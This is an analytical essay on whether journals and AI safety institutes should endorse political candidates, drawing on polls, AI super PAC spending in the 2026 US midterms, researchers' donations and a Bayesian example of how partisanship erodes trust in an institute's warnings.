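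The evidence supports calling the endorsements "ineffective" fairly well, at least for opinions of the candidates. "Unnecessary" is harder to defend as a criticism of the editors if it means that Biden would have won without the endorsements, since they could not have known that in October. Hyde's test is also narrow if it counts only benefits to science. *Nature*'s editors said they were considering the health of society as well as research, and an endorsement that saved lives would be valuable even if it did not benefit science. If the test includes such benefits, his exception is right in principle. It would apply to an endorsement with a real chance of changing the result, which is especially unlikely in a presidential election because voters already know a great deal about both candidates.

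### Middle courses

A journal that wants to say something about an election has several choices short of an endorsement.

The most common alternative to endorsing a candidate is a critical editorial, such as the ones in NEJM and *Science*. Editors can limit it to what an official has done in their own field, where they know more than most readers, and let readers decide how to vote. This avoids the weakest step in the case for endorsing, which is going from judging evidence to judging a whole candidate. A critical editorial also best fits the example of *Nature* in the 1930s.

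No experiment has separated the effect of criticizing a candidate from that of endorsing one, so it is unknown whether limiting themselves to criticism saves journals much trust. Outsiders often miss the difference. Chivers, a careful science journalist, listed *Science*, *The Lancet* and NEJM among the journals that backed Biden, and Kanter treated advocating against a candidate and endorsing one as the same error. An angry Trump supporter who reads a headline is unlikely to see the difference either.

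The content of a critical editorial probably matters more than whether it names the other candidate. NEJM's editors made claims that readers can check, such as "The government provided too few tests." But they also wrote "Do not let them keep their jobs," which is advice on how to vote, and so gave up much of the advantage of not endorsing anyone.

A journal can also compare the candidates' positions side by side. *Scientific American* did a version of this in 2012, when its editors graded both candidates' answers to questions on science. Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) offers a rationale by distinguishing the issue advocate, who tries to narrow people's choices to one, from the honest broker, who sets out the options and leaves the choice to others. A voter who cares about research funding learns more from a comparison of the candidates' policies than from an editorial that relies on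 readers' trust.

Comparisons have their own problems. The editors still choose the questions, and a candidate may refuse to answer. If one candidate denies well-established findings, an accurate comparison will make that candidate look worse, and some readers will call it biased. The editors then have to resist softening it. Grades and verdicts can make a comparison look like an endorsement, as happened with *Nature*'s 2012 comparison, which some people still count as one. The safest version has no overall verdict and gives sources for every statement. None of the experiments on journals tested such a comparison, so its effect on trust is unknown, though it contains little for opposing partisans to resent.

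Scientists can also sign a personal statement, as 81 Nobel laureates did for Biden in 2020. This lets them act on strong convictions without committing an institution. But a personal statement protects an institution only if readers don't associate the signer with it, and a journal's editor in chief is too closely associated with the journal for this to work. Laura Helmuth posted about the 2024 election on her own account and said that she was not speaking for *Scientific American*, yet Michigan Public reported her resignation together with the magazine's endorsement of Harris. Prasad advises that a person can't really be both a pundit and the editor in chief of *Science*.

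Hyde recommends that institutions hold an ethics review before any political advocacy. For a journal, this could mean writing down what the editors expect an endorsement to achieve, their evidence that it will, and whom it will harm. They could also publish their criteria before the parties choose their candidates. *Nature*'s list from 2023 would be a starting point, although "disdainful of cooperation" is vague enough to fit many politicians. Someone outside the journal, preferably a person who votes for the other party, could then judge whether the editors would apply the same criteria to a candidate they liked.

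## AI policy in party politics, and who has taken sides

Journal editors must decide at each presidential election whether to endorse a candidate. People who work on AI safety have faced a similar decision since August 2025, when AI investors began raising very large sums for American campaigns. So far, both parties are divided on AI regulation. The Trump administration is campaigning against state AI laws, but some Republicans defy it. Democrats wrote the best-known state laws, but a Democratic governor vetoed an early bill. The two largest campaign networks want opposite things from Congress, yet each supports candidates from both parties.

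### Divisions between the parties and within them

Much of the dispute is about whether states may regulate AI at all. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, so several states have written their own. Many AI investors want a single national law that overrides the state laws, an approach called preemption. In August 2025 they launched a campaign network, Leading the Future, to elect candidates who agree. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would align itself with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

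Some Republicans disagree with the White House on AI policy. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill he had proposed. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he attacked the AI industry's election spending in his campaign for the state Senate, won his June race and said he would keep working on AI policy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who ran for governor of Tennessee, opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws. Republicans also disagree about AI data centers. Trump called opponents of data centers "backwards and poor" in September 2026, but according to a headline on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, his own party wanted nothing to do with the industry.

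Democrats have also disagreed among themselves. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote a bill to regulate advanced AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it as too broad and a threat to innovation. Wiener later led the push for a narrower law, SB 53. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores was the main author of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* notes that legislators in several other states have used these two laws as models.

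Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping them in key races. A Democratic Congress now faces a Republican president who opposes state AI rules, so AI policy could easily become more partisan than it was during the campaign.

### What voters think

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters said its risks outweigh its benefits. In February, Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes Claude, quoted another poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

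These national averages can hide a difference between the parties, but the second one limits how large it can be. If Republicans and Democrats each made up half the public and every Democrat wanted more regulation, 38% of Republicans would also have to want it for the total to reach 69%. Some Democrats surely disagree, so the real share of Republicans must be higher, if the poll is accurate.

On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A vote against a data center may be about electricity bills or land rather than AI itself, but David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued in a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page that the elections weren't really about data centers and that voters want a pause on AI.

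People can want AI regulation without basing their vote on it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI rose in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. An issue that matters this little to most voters has probably not yet become part of their party loyalty, as climate change has.

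### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations

AI groups campaign mainly through two kinds of organization. One is the super PAC (political action committee), which may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates but may not give them money or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes their names. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which allowed companies to spend freely on elections.

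A 501(c)(4) organization is a nonprofit that promotes what tax law calls social welfare. Unlike a charity, it may lobby without limit and campaign for candidates, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Critics call such organizations "dark money" groups because they do not have to name their donors publicly. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the organization's name, but voters can't see who supplied the money.

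The main safety network, Public First, has a 501(c)(4) parent called Public First Action and three super PACs. These are Public First, the lead committee; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Transformer, a publication about AI politics, tracks their filings in *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. By the end of September 2026, the three committees had raised about $29.7 million, excluding transfers between them. About $24.3 million of that came from Public First Action, so roughly four fifths of the money came from donors the public can't identify.

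Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement when the known sum was only $5.5 million. It called the secrecy ironic because one of the group's main demands is more transparency from AI companies. The criticism is fair, and a larger sum makes it stronger. Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't disclose its donors either.

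People can also give directly to a candidate, in donations that campaign professionals call hard money. The law limits each donor to a few thousand dollars per election, but the candidate controls the money. The FEC publishes the donor's name and employer.

### Two networks with a foot in each party

Four people gave almost all of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker, puts the total raised at $80.8 million. The network had announced more than $140 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pledges, and money held by Build American AI, may explain part of the difference.

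Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Republican arm. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, but Anthropic (2026) said in its July announcement that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction matters legally, but it separates the company from the campaigns less than it might seem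 to, because when Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Citation Needed's *Public First* says that Anthropic is the network's chief funder, but by the network's own figures, only about a quarter of its money had come from Anthropic by the end of June. Most of the other donors are unnamed, so some of them could work at Anthropic.

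The table shows what the two networks spent directly on candidates, according to the Citation Needed and Transformer trackers. The Public First figures run to 1 December 2026.

| Network | Democratic arm | Of which, on Alex Bores | Arms that back Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $18.5 million | $8.2 million, against him | $18.8 million |
| Public First | $18.5 million | $15.0 million, for him | $7.9 million |

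Public First spent more than twice as much on Democrats as on Republicans, but four fifths of its Democratic money went to Bores's race. Excluding that race, both networks spent about two thirds of their money through arms that back Republicans. On these figures, neither looks like an ally of the Democratic Party.

Most of the spending was on primaries. Supporting one Republican against another means taking a side within the party, which the other party has little reason to mind, so it is a weaker form of partisanship than endorsing Biden against Trump. But Public First has sometimes opposed a Republican in a general election. Its Democratic arm spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado.

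Separate arms also let a network tell each party's voters what they like to hear, even on subjects unrelated to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, because he had "fought back against MAGA". Another ad promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the network also supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

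### Alex Bores's race in New York

The most expensive fight was over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary in June 2026 effectively decided who would go to Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat Bores because of the RAISE Act. Public First and other pro-safety super PACs spent about $19 million to elect him. (Some accounts give smaller totals because they count only the two main networks.)

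Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote and told both camps in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Leading the Future removed a candidate it disliked, but the winner did not share its views either. Public First failed to elect its preferred candidate despite spending almost twice as much.

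It is hard to say how much this money mattered. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the attacks also made Bores better known, and quoted him as saying the race had shown that an issue once thought minor was "at the forefront".

Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants to warn them that the industry will punish anyone who writes AI rules without consulting it, while Public First wants to assure them that it will defend them. A network could lose a race and still send that signal, so the result in one district is a poor measure of success.

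### From the first primaries to November

Most candidates backed by the two networks won their primaries. An article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, in summer 2026 says that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

| Contest | Money | Result |
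|---|---|---|
| Texas, Republican primary | Leading the Future: about $750,000 for Chris Gober by late February | Won |
| North Carolina's 4th district, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Won narrowly |
| Illinois's 2nd district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Lost |
| Texas's 35th district, Republican primary | Public First: $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz | Won after a runoff |
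| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | $8 million against Bores, $19 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, US Senate, November | Leading the Future: about $5 million for Darline Graham | Lost |

The money may well have helped in some of these races. Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf (The Texas Tribune, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), Public First's spending probably helped Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes at the time.

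But win rates exaggerate a network's influence if it mostly backs favorites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future is modelled on. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

AI groups became more cautious after the New York primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In November, Leading the Future lost its largest bet on a competitive race when Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline", in South Carolina.

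Stan reports that most Republicans either camp supported in the closest races also lost. That is weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because it was a good year for Democrats and many of those Republicans would have lost anyway. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Some donors have lost enthusiasm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told his staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

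### Companies, research institutes and individual researchers

Rogelberg's headline misleadingly calls the New York race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in their own names, and many of their colleagues disagreed with them. Mission Local found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and the groups supporting him.

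Anthropic's staff were more united. Six of them, including chief executive Dario Amodei, personally gave $3.15 million to Public First's lead committee. Amodei gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave almost as much. In October 2026 the company set aside 5% of its shares for a new public benefit fund, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises that none of the shares the fund holds will pay for lobbying or political giving. The promise doesn't cover the rest of the company or its employees.

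Several of the individual donors are AI safety researchers. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (making AI systems do what people intend), gave $400,000 to the lead committee and $100,000 each to the Democratic and Republican arms. Todor Markov, who works at Meta, gave each arm $50,000. Leike and Markov thus supported a policy in both parties, which is close to neutral for a campaign donor. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave $10,000 to the Democratic arm and does not appear among the Republican arm's main donors. Michael Cohen of the University of California gave the lead committee $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave it $250,000.

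Direct donations lean more clearly Democratic. Bores and Wiener, both Democrats, received more in direct donations from Anthropic's employees than any other candidates. Transformer reports that they also received donations from staff at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. Other donors worked at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.

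The most obvious reason for these gifts is that Bores and Wiener wrote the two leading state laws. A Republican who had written such a law might have attracted similar support, though a researcher donating to Fiefia, for example, would have been giving to a state race little known outside Utah.

Research institutes that are charities, like the owner of *Science*, may not endorse candidates. Their employees may donate, but public records list donors' employers alongside their names. A critic can therefore search the FEC's database for an institute and find which candidates its staff prefer, even if the institute has never commented on an election.

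### The charges of self-interest and partisanship

Critics accuse AI safety advocates of wanting regulation because it would benefit their companies and, separately, of favoring the Democrats.

Sacks made the first accusation in response to Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for laws requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. Under the plan, the government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that a rich company can afford and a new competitor can't.

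Anthropic had responded to a similar accusation in February, when it announced its first donation to Public First Action. It wrote that effective regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

The exemption answers part of the accusation, since a small company with a modest model would bear none of the costs. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to comply once its models became powerful enough, which is just when it would start to be a serious competitor. On the other hand, some of Amodei's proposals would restrict the leading companies first. A compulsory wait before using a new model is a strange request from a market leader, since it gives rivals time to catch up unless they have to wait equally long.

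Motives are hard to prove, and a rule that helps Anthropic could still be good for the public, so it is more useful to ask who else supports the rule. The OpenAI employees who gave to Bores were opposing their own president's political network and had no obvious reason to help Anthropic. Fiefia and Blackburn don't run AI companies. Their support is evidence against the idea that demand for AI regulation is merely Anthropic's business strategy, though it doesn't show that the policies are right.

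Leading the Future's donors have as much at stake as Anthropic, so anyone who distrusts Anthropic's money because of self-interest should also distrust theirs. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and Brockman helps run one. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stricter election finance laws, treats both sides as parts of one industry that is buying political influence. It counts over $180 million that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave to the industry's political groups before the midterms.

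Kovacevich blames Anthropic for starting the contest. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might never have existed without the company's efforts to pass state laws. The timing fits his account, because Anthropic gave cautious support to Wiener's amended bill in 2024 and the investors organized a year later. But lobbying for a law is ordinary politics, and the investors could have lobbied in response rather than create a $100 million election fund.

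The charge of partisanship has less support. Anthropic wrote in February that its policies "aren't partisan", and Public First's spending outside New York supports this. Blackburn was one of the first candidates the group backed. The appearance of partisanship comes mainly from the Bores race, researchers' personal donations, and the White House's opposition to state regulation. Campaigning for a state AI law now means opposing the president's policy, even if the law's sponsor is a Republican, and a voter who follows politics through the president may see that as siding with the Democrats.

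## What the journal evidence implies for AI safety researchers and institutions

None of the experiments described so far tested an endorsement by an AI safety institution, so their lessons for the field depend on how closely such an institution resembles a journal. Both want people of every party to believe what they publish, and an endorsement by either one gives the opposing candidate's supporters the same reason to doubt it. But the two differ in how well the public knows them, what people assume about their politics, how much they need both parties to listen, and whether they have money at stake.

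### How AI safety institutions differ from journals

Few voters could name an organization that studies the risks of AI. Americans generally can't name a living scientist, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", yet 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10.

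A little-known institute would probably lose more trust than a famous one among people who hear of its endorsement, since the endorsement may be the first thing they learn about it. The fictional park rangers' group was also unknown and lost a great deal of trust, though it campaigned much harder than a journal does. But far fewer people would hear of the institute's endorsement, and the loss would occur mainly among legislators, officials and journalists, who do know these institutes. This is a guess, because no experiment tested the same endorsement under both a famous name and an unknown one.

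There is better evidence on what people assume about AI researchers' politics. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5, with higher ratings being more favorable.

| Measure | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
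|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Liberals' overall rating minus conservatives' | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Variation in overall rating that ideology accounts for | 2% | 17% | 31% |

Conservatives had not yet come to associate AI science with their political opponents. By the earlier Bayes example, they therefore have more trust to lose when an AI institute endorses a Democrat. The low ratings suggest a smaller loss, since people can't withdraw trust they never had. But the worst rating was for causing unintended consequences, and respondents probably had in mind the people who build AI rather than those who warn about it. On balance, this difference should make the loss larger, and moderate evidence supports this.

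Those surveys ended in February 2025, before the AI campaign networks existed, and opinions of AI companies have since split by party. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the split partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and partly to the Trump administration's support for AI. An institute that criticizes AI companies could therefore start to look Democratic even if it endorses no one.

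Anthropic was an exception, with a party gap of only 1 point, even though it had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had made its first donation to Public First Action. An organization can apparently take a public stand on policy without losing favor with one party. However, the poll measured general brand reputation, and few respondents can have known about the donation.

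An AI safety institute needs both parties to listen to it, so the same loss of trust would harm it more than it would harm a journal. *Nature* can lose Republican readers and still publish good physics. An institute that tests AI models achieves little unless governments and companies act on the results, and control of the government changes hands. Such an institute also has more cross-party support to lose than a climate institute. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors stricter AI rules, found that 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal safety review of advanced models. This comparison between journals and institutes is the safest of the comparisons because it depends on what the institutes are for, not on how people react to an endorsement.

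AI companies have a much larger financial stake in AI rules than *Nature*'s editors had in a Biden victory, and the public has noticed. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought their main purpose was to benefit the companies. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans trust independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than any other group, while 34% do not trust AI companies' chief executives at all. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found that people would rather have scientific bodies and regulators than companies decide how it develops.

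A company may have less trust to lose by endorsing a candidate, because people already expect it to pursue its own interests. An independent institute has more to lose, because people trust it largely for its independence. If an institute takes money from AI companies, or its staff own shares in them, the public might be suspicious of both the endorsement and the financial ties. None of the experiments varied the endorser's financial stake, so this too is an inference.

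### How AI policy acquires a party label

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. After Republicans objected, the supporters dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias and stressed the public's right to inspect it. The bill then passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race. In both states, the bills became partisan when they involved race, which the parties already disagreed about.

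A politician's name can have the same effect. Verasight asked people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a randomly chosen part of the sample that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the left. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. This is direct experimental evidence that a party cue can reduce support for an AI policy among people in the opposing party. The experiment did not test how supporting the policy affects public trust in an expert, and Sanders is a stronger cue than most politicians would be.

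By contrast, AIPI's poll found similar support among Republicans (70%) and Democrats (68%) for a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The poll described the bill and named its sponsors, one Republican and one Democrat. Since everyone saw both names, the poll can't show that pairing them helped, but the pairing clearly did no great harm.

People in AI safety disagree about whether they can keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety advocates write, calls a left-right split a serious danger but describes it as arriving "almost inevitably". If so, an institute gains less by staying neutral, because its subject will become partisan anyway.

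Political parties can fight over a subject and still rely on some of the same experts. Alexander Furnas, who studies how policymakers use research, says in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that Democrats and Republicans want different things from tax policy but cite some of the same economists. If AI becomes a partisan issue, researchers whom both sides still trust will be more useful than they are now.

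### From publishing a finding to endorsing a candidate

The table ranks actions a researcher or institute can take by how much they are likely to reduce trust, from least to most. The ranking depends on how much each action reveals about party loyalty and, as on Donner's scale, how far it goes beyond the researcher's expertise. It also assumes that every action gets equal publicity. A small donation that nobody looks up will reduce trust less than a report that half of Congress reads.

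| Act | Closest evidence | Tested or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finding | Economists' posts about research, in Alabrese and colleagues | Tested on economists, extrapolated to AI |
| Testifying | State hearings, in Jacobson and colleagues | Observed, without an experiment |
| Supporting a bill | The fictional climate scientist of Kotcher and colleagues; the Sanders question, in Verasight | Partly tested, but not with an AI institute |
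| Rating candidates | None of the experiments | Extrapolated |
| Donating to a candidate | Scientists' political posts, in Alabrese and colleagues | Extrapolated |
| Endorsing a candidate | Journals and fictional organizations | Tested on other institutions, extrapolated to AI |

Even publishing can reduce trust, as the test with economists showed. An institute has to publish to do its job, but it can avoid adding partisan language to a result. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who thought it more acceptable to give opinions within one's own field than outside it. The scientists expected opinions within the field to bring a small net gain in reputation. That may be optimistic, although they expected political posts to reduce credibility more than the experiment found.

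Testifying to legislators looks fairly safe for AI safety researchers. Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 which of seven groups they should listen to about AI. On its ethical and social effects, legislators from both parties ranked academics second on average. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, so the ranking is a rough guide.

Two Colorado bills also suggest that academics can all take the same side on a bill without making the vote partisan. In 2021, a dozen advocacy groups testified for a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and the insurance industry testified against it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics testified for a bill restricting facial recognition and none against it, and it got more Republican votes than the insurance bill. The bills differed in many other ways, so the witnesses may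 not explain the difference in votes.

How much trust an institute loses by supporting a bill depends on who sponsors it. The climate scientist in the experiment by Kotcher and colleagues backed policies, but not a named politician's bill. Democrats wrote the two best-known state AI laws, so an institute that supports only those laws may look Democratic. Supporting a Republican's transparency bill on the same grounds would be good evidence that the institute cares about what a bill contains.

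Rating candidates is a larger step because it judges people rather than policies. It is also legally risky for a charity, since a rating can count as campaigning. Listing each candidate's votes and statements on AI, without a score, is closer to publishing a finding.

A donation can also harm an individual donor's career. *Eric Neyman's Shortform* calls for donations to a candidate, and advises anyone who might want a government job to read about the effect on their career first. Commenters on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* disagreed about that risk. One view was that a donation's effect on a career fades very quickly, if it exists at all. A reply called this irresponsible advice, because people working in government had said that the Trump administration was checking applicants' records of support for Democrats. This claim is second-hand, but if it turns out to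 be true, donors can't remove their donations from the public record.

### When the other party receives the test results

Suppose an institute tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and is legally free to endorse candidates. Before the 2028 election, it endorses the Democratic candidate, who loses. In 2029, it warns Republican officials that a new model is dangerous. How much should they believe the warning?

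Take an official who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. The institute's test flags 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. If the official trusts the institute to report its results honestly, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 79%.

Now suppose that, because of the endorsement, the official sees a 50% chance that the institute would raise the alarm about any model in order to embarrass the administration. The official would then expect a warning with probability 0.95 if the model is dangerous and 0.55 if it is safe. The new probability is only

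(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55) = 0.285 ÷ 0.67, or 43%.

Given the same model and the same test, an official who acts whenever they think danger is more likely than not would have acted before the endorsement but will not act after it.

In this example, the endorsement damages the credibility of only the institute's warnings, which are the reports that matter most. If the institute had reported that the model was safe, the official would believe it as much as ever, because an institute that wanted to embarrass the administration would not have said so.

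An endorsement can also make an institute's test results for particular companies look biased, because OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposite sides of the fight over AI rules. If the institute has endorsed a candidate supported by the side Anthropic funded, an official may read a bad result for OpenAI as revenge and a good result for Anthropic as a favor. Any company that fails a test can also cite the endorsement as a reason to dispute the result.

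The probabilities are invented, but there is evidence that real policymakers choose experts partly by politics. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on scientific research, they cited think tanks more than any other source. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. This is a correlation, and committees may cite like-minded think tanks because those think tanks write about the questions the committees are asking. Whatever the reason, the result is discouraging for an institute that wants committees under either party to use its work.

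Republican officials also start with less trust in scientists. In a survey of more than 3,000 political elites and policymakers (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), 96% of Democratic elites trusted scientists at least partly to provide unbiased knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republican elites, according to Digital Journal.

Unlike survey respondents, officials can check the institute's finding. Suppose the government's own staff repeat the test on the model and also find it dangerous. If their test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the institute's, the official's estimate rises from 43% to 87%. The endorsement would then have delayed the government without reducing safety, provided that the government has the staff and access to run the test. That condition is demanding when a company wants to release a model within weeks.

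### The case for taking sides

People who want AI safety advocates to take part in elections can accept everything above and still think that doing so is worth the loss of trust. Trust is useful only if it affects what governments do. Most voters in both parties already want safety review, yet Congress has not required it, so a lack of credible research may not be the obstacle. If well-funded opponents of regulation decide who sits in Congress, officials may never have the power to act on a test result, even if they believe it.

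*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends finding and nominating a good candidate while public concern about AI is high. Primaries are a sensible place to start because voters choosing between two Republicans, or two Democrats, can support AI rules without voting against their party.

The shortage of time is a weaker argument for endorsing a candidate than it first appears. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, an institute has less reason to preserve its reputation for benefits decades from now, and more reason to use it now. But the most dangerous years would then fall within the next one or two presidential terms, when either party could hold office, so an institute that gives up one party's trust in 2028 may need it in 2029.

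The argument about opponents' money is stronger, because money can win votes in ways an editorial can't. Voters already know the presidential candidates, but campaign money often goes to House primaries, where many voters know little about the candidates and can't choose by party label. The money pays for advertisements that voters see repeatedly, and for staff who find supporters and make sure they vote. Early money can also attract more support. Neyman guessed that donations in a campaign's first 24 hours were worth about 20% more than later ones, because they would generate good press.

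A small number of votes can decide a race. Valerie Foushee led in North Carolina by little more than 1,000 votes. If Public First's $1.6 million persuaded just over 500 people who would otherwise have voted for her opponent, it decided the race, at roughly $3,000 a vote. Nobody knows whether it did, and the network's far larger spending on Alex Bores failed.

An advertisement also doesn't depend on the public's trust in AI researchers, because it can praise a candidate's record on any subject without mentioning a safety institute. Its funders can therefore be separate from the people who supply the evidence. The best argument for taking sides thus applies to political organizations and donors, and gives an institute that tests models little reason to join them.

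Donors can also give for the wrong reasons. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, another LessWrong essay, describes the writer's discomfort about donating to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate from the effective altruism movement. The writer felt that people were giving to him because he was one of their own, and that candidates could attract money simply by mentioning AI safety. The essay still concludes that important political goals require many people to act together.

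### Ways to limit the damage

The most common safeguard is a separate political arm. An institute leaves elections to a sister organization with its own legal status and accounts, which protects a charity's tax exemption if the two keep their money and activities apart. None of the experiments described here tested whether this arrangement also protects trust. An official who suspects bias will look for shared names, leaders and donors, so an arm with the institute's name and director probably offers little protection. A group with its own board, staff and funders should offer more.

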